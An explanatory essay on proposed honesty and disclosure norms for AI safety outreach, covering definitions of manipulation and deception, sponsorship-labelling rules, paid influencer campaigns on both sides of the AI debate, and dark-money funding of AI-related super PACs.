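# Proposed codes and norms for honest, non-manipulative AI safety outreach

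## What AI safety outreach is and why people have proposed rules for it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential (existential risk). Outreach is any organized attempt to inform, persuade or recruit people outside a group, such as a student reading course or a sponsored video. A lot of AI safety outreach is also recruitment, meaning that it aims to bring people into a group, career or campaign. Much of the early work came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to do good, and EA donors funded a good deal of it.

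AI safety outreach asks people to believe contested claims. Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A newcomer can hardly settle the question alone, and may be deciding whether to leave a degree or a job over it. That is roughly why organizers (the people who run local groups, courses and retreats), funders and critics have proposed norms, which are shared expectations about conduct, written or unwritten. A code is a written set of norms that a named body has issued, endorsed or agreed to follow.

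### The main kinds of outreach

Many people first encounter AI safety through student groups, which usually offer an introductory fellowship, a weekly reading and discussion course for newcomers. Most of the groups' money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker funded by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. In July 2025 it began funding student organizers through Kairos, which trains people for AI safety work. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the program that now pays and mentors those organizers. In 2026 Kairos reported $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and said that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that Kairos funds, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities in July 2026. It looks for potential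 founders on LinkedIn, Reddit and Discord, then screens them in a short call for "mission alignment" and other qualities.

Retreats and workshops are much smaller. Kairos expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each, but it considers them the best way it knows to move people who have already encountered AI safety into full-time work on it. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start to have an impact within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to assume. It attributes this largely to a stronger sense of urgency, with more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs.

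BlueDot Impact runs free online courses. On its *About us* page, it reports having trained more than 10,000 people since it began as Cambridge reading groups in 2021, with $71 million raised and $12.6 million awarded in grants. BlueDot says openly that it wants to find people who could help with AI safety and support them to work on it full-time.

The movement tries to reach everybody else through video. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views across its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one collaboration it paid for drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The Future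 of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some organizations make their own videos instead. The first two long videos from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in EA, have passed 10 million and 3 million views.

Political campaigning came later. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, describes a movement that for years preferred an "inside game" of jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, and only recently took up protests and hunger strikes. Groups such as PauseAI want the public to press for a halt to the most advanced AI development, though their demonstrations have often been very small. Participants in Kairos's programs have also canvassed for candidates who care about AI safety. On the other side, the super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025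 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives.

A Coefficient Giving recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Only some of that money would go to outreach, but even a small share would far exceed current outreach budgets.

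### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Critics often call outreach manipulative, and organizers often reply that they are only persuading. Rational persuasion is influence by giving reasons. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A threat proposes to make someone worse off for refusing, while an offer proposes to make them better off for accepting. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce, and by that standard a free flight to a retreat is not coercive. Some philosophers think offers can coerce too. Joel Feinberg argued that an offer can coerce a person whose only alternative is unacceptable, but few students choosing between summer programs are in that position.

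*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines deception in the traditional sense as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. People can deceive without lying, by making a true statement chosen to mislead or by staying silent. Thomas Carson widens the definition to cover people who cause a false belief without believing it true themselves, even if they have no view either way. Under Carson's definition, an organizer who assures students that AI safety has plenty of jobs, with no idea whether it does, has deceived them if the jobs don't exist.

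Manipulation is harder to define. Suppose an organizer wants a student to apply for a summer AI safety fellowship rather than take an internship. Explaining the case for each option would be persuasion. But the organizer might instead send a course sign-up form with the fellowship box already ticked, because people tend to leave such boxes alone. The organizer might say that only two places remain when there are ten, or say, truthfully, that friends in the group will think less of anyone who takes the internship.

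Each tactic fits a different account of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026). The ticked box fits the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for example, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily notice. But guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, and most people still call them manipulative. Broadening the account to cover every non-rational influence would wrongly include graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for an interview. A video about AI is likewise not manipulative merely because it is frightening.

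The false count of places is trickery. On this account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention fixed on something of little relevance. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about who decides what is faulty. If the test is what the influencer thinks, an organizer who sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone does not manipulate students by making them afraid. If the test is whether the fear is appropriate, the answer depends on how dangerous AI is, which is disputed. It is also hard to judge when attention is misdirected. The YouTuber Drew Spartz told an audience of creators that a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it drew 10 million views. He had found that detail in the research paper, but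 he chose it to attract viewers.

The warning about disappointed friends works by pressure rather than deception. It makes refusing unpleasant, but not enough to amount to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, so manipulation by trickery needs a separate explanation.

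Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that one person manipulates another by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. A workable definition along these lines is influence that works by deceiving people, or by bypassing their judgment or exploiting weaknesses in it, rather than by giving them reasons. This is slightly untidy, but Shlomo Cohen argues that no tidy definition exists. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. Most of the proposed rules for outreach follow this approach and deal with sponsors or invitations rather than manipulation as such. A good motive does not rule out manipulation, since Marcia Baron holds that a person can manipulate without noticing, by wanting a result and being reckless about how to get it.

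*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a persuader who argues sincerely, from true premises, for a conclusion they think justified, but who deliberately leaves out a true fact for fear that the listener will draw the wrong lesson from it. An organizer who believes what they teach might keep quiet about expert skepticism for this reason. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, but only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Running out of time is a fair excuse, up to a point, and so is having an obvious role, since nobody expects a salesperson to present the case against the product. By the same reasoning, a speaker at a PauseAI rally may leave out more than the leader of a reading course, whose students are likely to assume that they are getting the whole picture.

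### Why have rules

Respect for the person addressed would be a reason for rules even if manipulation never did any harm. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as good as a sound one if it moves the target. This is Kant's complaint about using a person as a thing. Massimo Renzo extends it to manipulation for the target's own benefit, because the manipulator still decides which ends the target will pursue and how. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much of the manipulation in ordinary life, including courtship, is harmless or even valuable. A common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls natural, is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the wrong. People who hold this view can still disagree about whether the danger from AI could justify manipulative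 recruiting, but on most versions of it, an honest method that worked as well would be better.

The argument from trust comes from within EA and concerns the consequences of dishonesty. In *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, written during a fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Emily Tench (2017) compares trust to a shared water supply. Everyone needs clean water, but each person finds it convenient to dump rubbish in it, and one person's rubbish makes little difference. If everyone does this, nobody has clean water. Trust is also a common resource, and it is protected by norms against lying, which people enforce by thinking worse of liars. Members of a community can do more damage than a lone individual because outsiders hold one member's conduct against all the others. Tench concludes that community members should be more honest than common-sense morality requires,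 and should avoid misleading others with true statements as well as false ones.

Her main example is GiveWell, a charity evaluator with ties to EA. Its founding staff, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted it on blogs and email forums while hiding their connection to it. Tench calls this astroturfing, which means making an organized campaign look like spontaneous public feeling. After people found out, GiveWell published a full disclosure and an apology and wrote to its existing donors. Tench thinks this reduced the damage but didn't undo it.

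AI safety groups face the same temptation. A group that exaggerates may fill its course this term, but if the students later feel tricked, groups on other campuses will suffer too. Nobody in this argument has measured the size of that harm; Tench reasons from incentives and a few cases. Her argument also depends largely on the dishonesty being discovered. But one of her points applies even to undiscovered lies. She argues that dishonesty spreads because newcomers adapt to the level of honesty they find.

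She also argues that if someone lies for a cause that turns out to be mistaken, the mistake grows with each person deceived. If the liar had shared the real reasoning, one of the listeners might have caught the error. This gives a further reason for rules, since recruits who adopt a view because others hold it are less able to catch errors than those who hold it for good reasons. The concern applies to AI safety because well-meant work may backfire. A commenter on the Kairos announcement asked how it would make sure that its trainees did not help AI companies move faster, and wanted a "pretty robust programme" to encourage people to leave if they thought they were making things worse. Another commenter, who runs a student group, replied that Kairos already helps people judge such questions, including whether to work on safety inside the companies. Both approaches rely on recruits who can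 weigh the arguments themselves.

### The five proposed norms

Most of the proposals come down to five norms. Critics, including journalists, press hardest for groups to say who pays for their outreach. They ask the same of the AI industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that over 80 influencers on X had likely taken money to promote largely pro-industry articles, mostly without disclosing it. Both organizers and critics ask groups to be open about their aims, beliefs and methods, so that a student who joins a course knows what the people running it hope will happen next. The norm against pressuring people, which includes letting them decline, drift away or leave, comes mainly from organizers and from CEA, which supports EA groups and has written much of the guidance for student organizers. Organizers also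 tend to say that outreach should help people reach their own view. Funders agree, and they have an obvious interest in the judgment of the people whose training they pay for. The fifth norm, that nobody should present recruitment as education, comes mostly from critics.

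## Saying who pays for videos and creator programmes

Full disclosure for a sponsored video would include who paid, where the payer's money comes from, and how much control the payer had over the script. People tend to forget the script, but a creator who takes a fee and writes whatever they like is in a different position from one who reads out a prepared text, and viewers usually can't tell which they are watching.

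Two Instagram posts from April 2026 show that an advertising label can leave out who paid. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, said that it was important to keep building AI in the US. Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told 412,000 followers much the same. Both marked their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. The advertiser was Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the industry-backed super PAC network Leading the Future, according to a WIRED investigation. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, quotes the investigation at length. Followers also did not learn that Build American AI gives creators sample lines, one of which warns that China could "take jobs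 that should be here in the US".

Naming the sponsor is less important in an ordinary advertisement, because viewers can guess who paid when a creator holds up a bottle of shampoo and writes "ad". A video in favor of American AI may show no product, which makes the sponsor harder to guess.

### The rules in the United States and Britain

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, covers paid recommendations in its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023. The Guides explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive business practices and are not a separate law.

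The FTC first asks whether a message is an endorsement, meaning a promotional message that people are likely to take as the speaker's own opinion rather than the advertiser's. It then looks for a "material connection", such as a payment, a free product or a family tie, that people would not expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. If there is one, the creator has to disclose it so that people can't easily miss it. On social media, that means viewers should not have to click on anything to find it. If a video makes the endorsement both aloud and on screen, it should make the disclosure both ways too. The creator does not have to give the full details of the deal, only enough for people to judge its significance. The FTC can hold the creator, the advertiser and any agency between them responsible.

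Even where the Guides apply, nobody has to say who funds the sponsor or who wrote the script. The Guides also hardly apply to AI safety outreach, because the FTC regulates commerce and its authority over corporations is mostly limited to those that operate for profit. A video that asks viewers to support a law isn't selling anything, and the US constitution protects political speech more strongly than advertising. The Guides would cover a company that paid a YouTuber to recommend its course on AI, but probably not a nonprofit that paid the same YouTuber to say that AI might kill everyone. Federal election rules require disclaimers on some political advertisements that a campaign pays to place on a website or app, but they don't require influencers to disclose payments for posts on their own accounts.

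The platforms' own rules go a little further. YouTube tells creators to tick a box if a third party has paid for any part of a video, even if that party has no product to sell. For the first few seconds, viewers then see a notice that mentions paid promotion but doesn't name the sponsor. Instagram's "paid partnership" label can name it. TikTok bans paid political advertising, including payments to creators, but TikTok decides whether a patriotic message about AI counts as political. SM4, the marketing agency that ran Build American AI's campaign, was offering creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video.

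Creators don't necessarily disclose who pays them. *Pay to Say*, an October 2026 report by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, describes a sting in which 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment.

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's self-funded regulator, treats a creator's post as an advertisement if the sponsor both paid for it and controlled its content. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, requires only payment, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. But consumer law concerns businesses promoting products. The advertising code can also cover causes, though it exempts material whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. So if a British nonprofit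 pays for a video about AI risk, its duty to label the video may depend on how much it controlled the script, which outsiders rarely know.

### What AI safety groups have paid for

The SciShow episode with 1.8 million views credited its sponsor, ControlAI, the British nonprofit also behind the sponsored video with 1.6 million views. Critics who made response videos went on to investigate ControlAI. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, told The Washington Post that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI company hype, and a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. He said his own view leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

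That is some evidence of independence, since ControlAI evidently did not insist on a presenter who agreed with it. But it doesn't show who had final approval of the script. A sponsor can have the right to approve every line, even if the presenter privately disagrees, and the newspaper's account of the deal does not give its terms.

Another ControlAI partner, Rational Animations, was more open about this. The channel, which makes animated explainers, produced a video arguing that AI far smarter than humans would pose a significant extinction risk. When it announced the video, it disclosed that Arthur Frost, one of its writers, had written the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive. It also disclosed that they had adapted the script from *The Compendium*, a longer text on the subject, and that ControlAI had given extensive feedback over several rounds. Viewers who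 know this can treat the video as ControlAI's case rather than an independent channel's conclusion. This disclosure would be most useful on the video itself, where people who have never heard of either organization would see it.

Even so, the partnership bothered some sympathetic viewers. In the discussion under *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, one reader called the video great but wished it had ended with a general overview of what people can do, instead of asking them to support or join ControlAI. The reader thought a general ending would be less likely to betray people's trust. Another asked whether the complaint was about ControlAI in particular or would apply to any organization. It seems reasonable to apply it to any, because viewers have a special reason to want to know who paid for a video when it asks them to support its sponsor.

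The sponsor's name may not mean much to viewers, though. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, a much more specific position than concern about safety. Someone who sees "ControlAI" in the credits of a science video would have to look that up. The critic who writes the blog fromjason.xyz complains that people watching Green's AI videos would never know that many see such warnings as a strategy for putting the technology in the hands of a few billionaires. ControlAI would presumably reject that description of its motives, and a sponsor can hardly be expected to publish its opponents' theories about it. But viewers need to know who the sponsor is before they can look into those theories.

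The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has spread its money more widely, funding 30 projects through its digital media accelerator. These are harder to judge as a group because the videos that AI safety groups back vary so much. Some don't discuss extinction, but explain how researchers measure AI progress or give examples of AI systems behaving unexpectedly. Some of the creators mostly post about other topics. A viewer could easily watch one of these videos without guessing that an advocacy group was involved, so a label is more useful here than on a video with "killing you" in the title. The publicly reported terms are about budgets. FLI's application form gives the planned monthly spending, but that doesn't tell viewers whether FLI reviews drafts.

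FLI controls the messages more tightly in its other big campaign, Protect What's Human. It launched the campaign in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million to push for stricter regulation of advanced AI, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Most of what is known about the campaign's use of creators comes from *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu. The piece is hostile to both sides of the AI debate, but it describes the campaign's recruitment page in some detail. People First, the public relations firm in charge, wanted construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, with no minimum number of followers. Creators worked to a common framework, made revisions, posted the result and were paid 10 to 15 working days later.

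A veteran who is worried about AI can honestly say so. But the campaign chose these people because they look like members of the public with no stake in the matter, and a fee undermines that impression. FLI announced the campaign under its own name, but people who see a carpenter's video in their feed won't have read the announcement, so FLI's name needs to be on the video.

The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, California, raises a different problem. It supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about books, and required 60% of each fellow's content during the program to be about AI's effects on society. The rule didn't specify what fellows had to conclude, and content about workplace automation counted as well as content about catastrophe. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is about 70% women,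 mostly covers AI in relation to jobs.

This condition is fairly mild, and journalism fellowships often specify a topic too. But a quota influences what an audience sees in a way that viewers can't detect from any single video. Followers might notice that a favorite creator is posting much more about AI and conclude that AI is becoming more alarming. The usual sponsorship label covers only one video, with one sponsor and one message. Fellows would do better to announce at the start that they have joined a program, say who funds it and what it requires, and keep this information on their profiles until the program ends.

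Labels help even less when the person posting is unpaid. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, advertised for a social media and community manager at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. According to Huxiu, the job involved contacting creators and people who cut long videos into short clips, to "build the amplifier network". If those people share the material because they like it, they have no payment to disclose, but viewers may still mistake a coordinated push for many people independently becoming worried.

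### Sabine Hossenfelder's account

On September 5, 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about being offered money to tell her viewers that AI would kill them. According to Huxiu, the offer came from a lobbying organization that would not reveal who was funding it. The fee was high, and the organization had already written the script. Hossenfelder would have had little say over which papers she cited, which warnings she repeated or even how frightened she looked. She refused. She also said that money is available for optimistic videos about AI as well as frightening ones, and that the great majority of such deals never become public.

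Huxiu's account is one person's report of one offer, and it does not name the organization that made it. There is therefore no reply from the organization to compare with her account, and no way to trace the money. Nothing in the account links the offer to ControlAI, FLI or any other group. Her estimate of how many deals stay hidden is also hard to check, because disclosed deals don't show how many go undisclosed. Still, she had little obvious reason to invent an offer she turned down, and it resembles what WIRED documented on the industry's side.

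If her account is accurate, the usual label would have been nearly useless. If she had accepted and put the organization's name on the screen, viewers would have known who paid her, as the FTC would want for a product. But they would still have thought that a physicist had read the papers, picked the important ones and found them frightening.

### The industry's campaigns

Build American AI's campaign worked similarly. A staff member at SM4 told WIRED that the client wanted "a push to mention China and America". The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family, and a briefing document for influencers described plans to extend it to left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. A Republican operative responded to WIRED's request for comment on this supposedly left-leaning material.

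OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, but OpenAI has said that the company itself has given it no money and has no organizational relationship with it. The Tech Oversight Project's description of the network behind the campaign as "OpenAI-funded" is therefore misleading. A disclosure that named only Build American AI would leave viewers to work out the funding for themselves. Disclosing who is behind a political group is a separate problem, but the group has to be named first.

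Most of the posts that Model Republic investigated in November 2026 had no label. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the investigation, found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns that appeared to run through Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company. Each campaign promoted a particular web page. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration is right about China and AI chips. Only one post both disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

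Dowdell traced the links, which sent readers through a tracking address with a code for the creator and the campaign before they reached the article. More than 8,000 posts used that address, most of them unrelated to AI. Many of the links ended in tags that named Urban Legend as the source of the traffic. In 2021, the same address handled links from a domain that WIRED later traced to the company. An archived copy of Urban Legend's terms says it pays creators for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links also invited followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend.

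This is good circumstantial evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence that any particular post earned its author money, and weaker still about who hired the company. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is not neutral either, since its social media accounts belong to The Midas Project, a watchdog that has investigated Leading the Future. To its credit, Model Republic reports that three of the promoted articles were cautious or pro-safety, so the AI industry's allies may not have been the only customers.

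Some of the promoted articles were apparently advertisements too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles in the campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Anyone who clicked through might have seen that, but many people on social media read only the post and would have missed it.

### Do viewers notice, and does it change their minds?

Experiments suggest that people often miss disclosures. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people an advertisement presented as an online news story, varying the wording and position of its label. Only 17 people, about 7%, recognized the story as advertising. People were more likely to recognize it when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page than at the top, and when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored" rather than something vaguer. In a second experiment, which used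 eye tracking, 90% of participants looked at a label in the middle of the page and 40% at one at the top. People who recognized the advertisement generally thought less of it.

In *Sponsorship Disclosure* (2012), Sophie Boerman, Eva van Reijmersdal and Peter Neijens showed 116 people a television program with no sponsorship notice, a three-second notice or a six-second notice. The six-second notice made viewers more critical of the sponsored content than the three-second notice did, which lowered their opinion of the brand. Both notices made people more likely to remember the brand, which a little-known nonprofit might want.

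A 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure helps people recognize sponsored content, makes them more resistant to it, and lowers their opinion of the brand and the source.

There is at least one exception. Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair (2020), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, ran a field experiment with about 200,000 users of a restaurant search app. Some users saw a restaurant's listing labelled as a paid advertisement, and others saw the same listing without the label. The label increased calls to the restaurant by 77%, probably because people took paying for an advertisement as a sign that the restaurant was confident in its food. This probably doesn't transfer well to AI risk, because a bad restaurant wastes its money attracting customers who never come back, while a wealthy donor can keep paying for a mistaken message indefinitely.

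In theory, disclosure might help some creators and hurt others. *Signaling in Paid Product Placements* (Li, 2026) models creators who have a sponsor that suits their audience well, one that suits it badly, or no sponsor. Those with a sponsor choose whether to disclose it prominently. Viewers see how prominent the disclosure is and click if they expect to enjoy the video enough to justify the effort. The model assumes that prominent disclosure harms a creator's reputation, and does more harm when the sponsor is a bad match. As a result, creators with well-matched sponsors may disclose prominently more often than the rest, and viewers come to read a prominent label as a good sign.

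Now suppose that a platform forces every sponsored creator to disclose prominently. Say viewers value a video with a well-matched sponsor at 10 and one with a badly matched sponsor at 1, and four in five sponsors are well matched. Viewers who see the label then expect an average value of 8.2. They would have expected nearly 10 if almost all the creators using the label before the rule had been well matched. Viewers may also expect less from videos without a prominent label, because they no longer hope to find a well-matched sponsor among them. Clicks fall for both groups of videos, so a platform that depends on clicks may prefer not to enforce its own rule. Li reports evidence that streamers on the video platform Twitch do choose strategically when to disclose prominently, but the data can't identify streamers who disclose nothing.

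All of this research is about brands and entertainment, not warnings about AI. It supports putting the sponsor's name on screen, in plain words, for long enough to read. We can only guess how much a viewer would discount a warning about extinction after seeing ControlAI's name.

### The objection that disclosure discredits true messages

If AI is as dangerous as ControlAI thinks, a label that makes viewers dismiss the warning leaves them worse informed. The facts in a video are no less true because someone paid for it. Labelling is also unfair if AI safety groups label their videos and the industry's allies do not, because it puts the honest side at a disadvantage.

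The objection has some force, but it assumes that viewers could otherwise judge the message on its merits, and mostly they can't. They rely on the creator to have checked the claims and chosen what to include, and a sponsor may have influenced both. A video can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the experts who disagree. Knowing who paid helps viewers decide how far to trust the selection. Trusting a sponsored video somewhat less is reasonable, though dismissing everything sponsored is not.

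If a group worries that viewers will discount a video too heavily once they know who paid for it, it can give the creator full control of the script and say so on screen, or it can publish the contract. Either is better than not disclosing the funding. If the group isn't willing to give up control, viewers have good reason to be wary.

Hiding the funding is also risky, because these campaigns have to approach many strangers. WIRED learned about Build American AI's campaign when SM4 invited Taylor Lorenz, the journalist who later wrote the story, to take part. Hossenfelder made a video about the offer she received. GiveWell's hidden self-promotion also came to light.

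## Naming donors and parent organizations in political campaigns

An election ad can name the group that paid for it and still give voters little idea who funded that group. In Texas in 2026, Defending Our Values PAC ran ads for a Republican candidate and Jobs and Democracy PAC ran ads for a Democrat. Both PACs had received millions of dollars from Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, but *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the ads didn't mention AI. The AI industry's network, Leading the Future, worked in much the same way, supporting Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

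Voters might want to know who funded a campaign group and whether another organization set it up. A group can disclose one and not the other.

### Where the donor's name drops out

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it acts independently of candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the names. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a "social welfare" nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors publicly. It can support candidates as long as that isn't its primary activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending.

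Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which gives it to a super PAC, which buys ads. The super PAC accurately reports $1 million from the nonprofit, but the donor's name doesn't appear in the report. If the donor had given the money directly to the super PAC, the name would be public. Political spending is usually called "dark money" when nobody has to name the original donors publicly.

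A donor who gives to a super PAC shortly before an election may also stay hidden until after the vote, because super PACs report their donors at intervals.

### Public First Action in 2026

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs: one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values), and one that is bipartisan (Public First PAC). In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads. In April, Anthropic revealed that it had barred the money from being used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither organization had mentioned the restriction before Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

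Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First Action by making it look like a serious rival to Leading the Future. So naming a donor isn't always enough, because people can still be wrong about what the money is for.

The restriction also raised the question of who was paying for the ads. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports, based on the latest filings, that Public First Action had by then passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic was its only publicly known donor. If the restriction held, none of the $5.5 million came from Anthropic, so it must have come from people or organizations whose names were not public. Public First Action declined to name them, citing a general policy. Six other people gave directly to the super PACs, so their names were in the filings, including Jan Leike, who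 leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious motive to embarrass an AI safety group.

Anthropic's restriction probably separates its money from elections less than it seems to. If Anthropic pays for the educational work, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on campaigning. Since election spending must stay below roughly half of the nonprofit's total, every dollar spent on education also lets it spend more on elections. Educational work can also look a lot like campaigning. One Public First Action ad said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it doesn't necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

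The least visible payment went to another group's super PAC. Before Colorado's June 30 primary, Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which works to mobilize Latino voters and elect Latino candidates. Latino Victory Fund reported spending $1 million each on ads supporting Manny Rutinel, a Democratic candidate for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI Act, and ads opposing his opponent, Shannon Bird. The online ads seem to have been about immigration, drug prices and voting rights rather than AI. Voters could find out that Latino Victory Fund was paying for the ads, but the group didn't have to report where the money came from until July. Rutinel won, and Transformer reported the payment the next day in *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

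When asked, Public First Action confirmed the payment but said that it had not paid for any particular ads and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen which ones to run. The arrangement was legal and had ordinary reasons behind it, since groups like Latino Victory Fund can be better at getting people to vote and about 40% of the district is Latino. These reasons don't explain why neither group announced the payment. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance rules, was told about the tactic but not who had used it. She said it resembled the way other groups time transfers around reporting deadlines. Earlier in the year, Public First Action had also supported Scott Wiener, a candidate in California, through another group's PAC, and that support became public well before election day. It could have done the same in Colorado. Even the July report would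 have led voters only to Public First Action, not to its donors.

Public First Action had given its own super PACs over $11 million by the end of June, and Koltai's figures from early November add up to $24.3 million: $15.4 million for Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million for Defending Our Values and $1 million for Public First PAC. Public First PAC then passed over $4 million to the other two, so anyone tracing the money has to read another set of filings. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million in all, as Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, but outsiders can't check that figure.

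Public First Action doesn't appear to have started naming its donors after the criticism, but some of the donors were more open. When Anthropic announced another $20 million gift in July, it said that neither of its gifts could be used to influence any federal, state or local election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to a super PAC, so that gift is on the public record (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). In October, Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener, and this time the press reported it about three weeks before the vote (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

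### Humans First and the Center for AI Safety

A list of donors may not show who started a group. Humans First launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan movement of ordinary people worried about AI, with a conservative wing and a progressive one. It held town halls and asked politicians to refuse money from big AI companies. That same month, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called it a fake grassroots movement and a "censorship vehicle" in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He wrote that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal had incorporated Humans First in California without advertising that they worked for the Center for AI Safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared the article in a post that got over 21 million views.

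Schachtel's main factual claim holds up. In January, Zhang, the center's managing director, and Agarwal, who worked there on special projects, incorporated what became Humans First, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. A March 3 trademark application, shown on Trademarkdir's *HUMANS FIRST* page, lists Humans First itself as the owner. One would expect this of any separately incorporated group, whoever set it up, so the application neither supports nor weakens Schachtel's claim.

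When a Spitfire News reporter asked about funding at a New York town hall in March, a Humans First organizer said that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group. Another organizer, Jeremy Ornstein, said that the center had also made an initial loan, which Humans First would repay from donations, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's War Room show who helped start Humans First, rejected the suggestion that he had been used, saying, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." Allen had been thinking about such a movement before talks with the center began in 2025.

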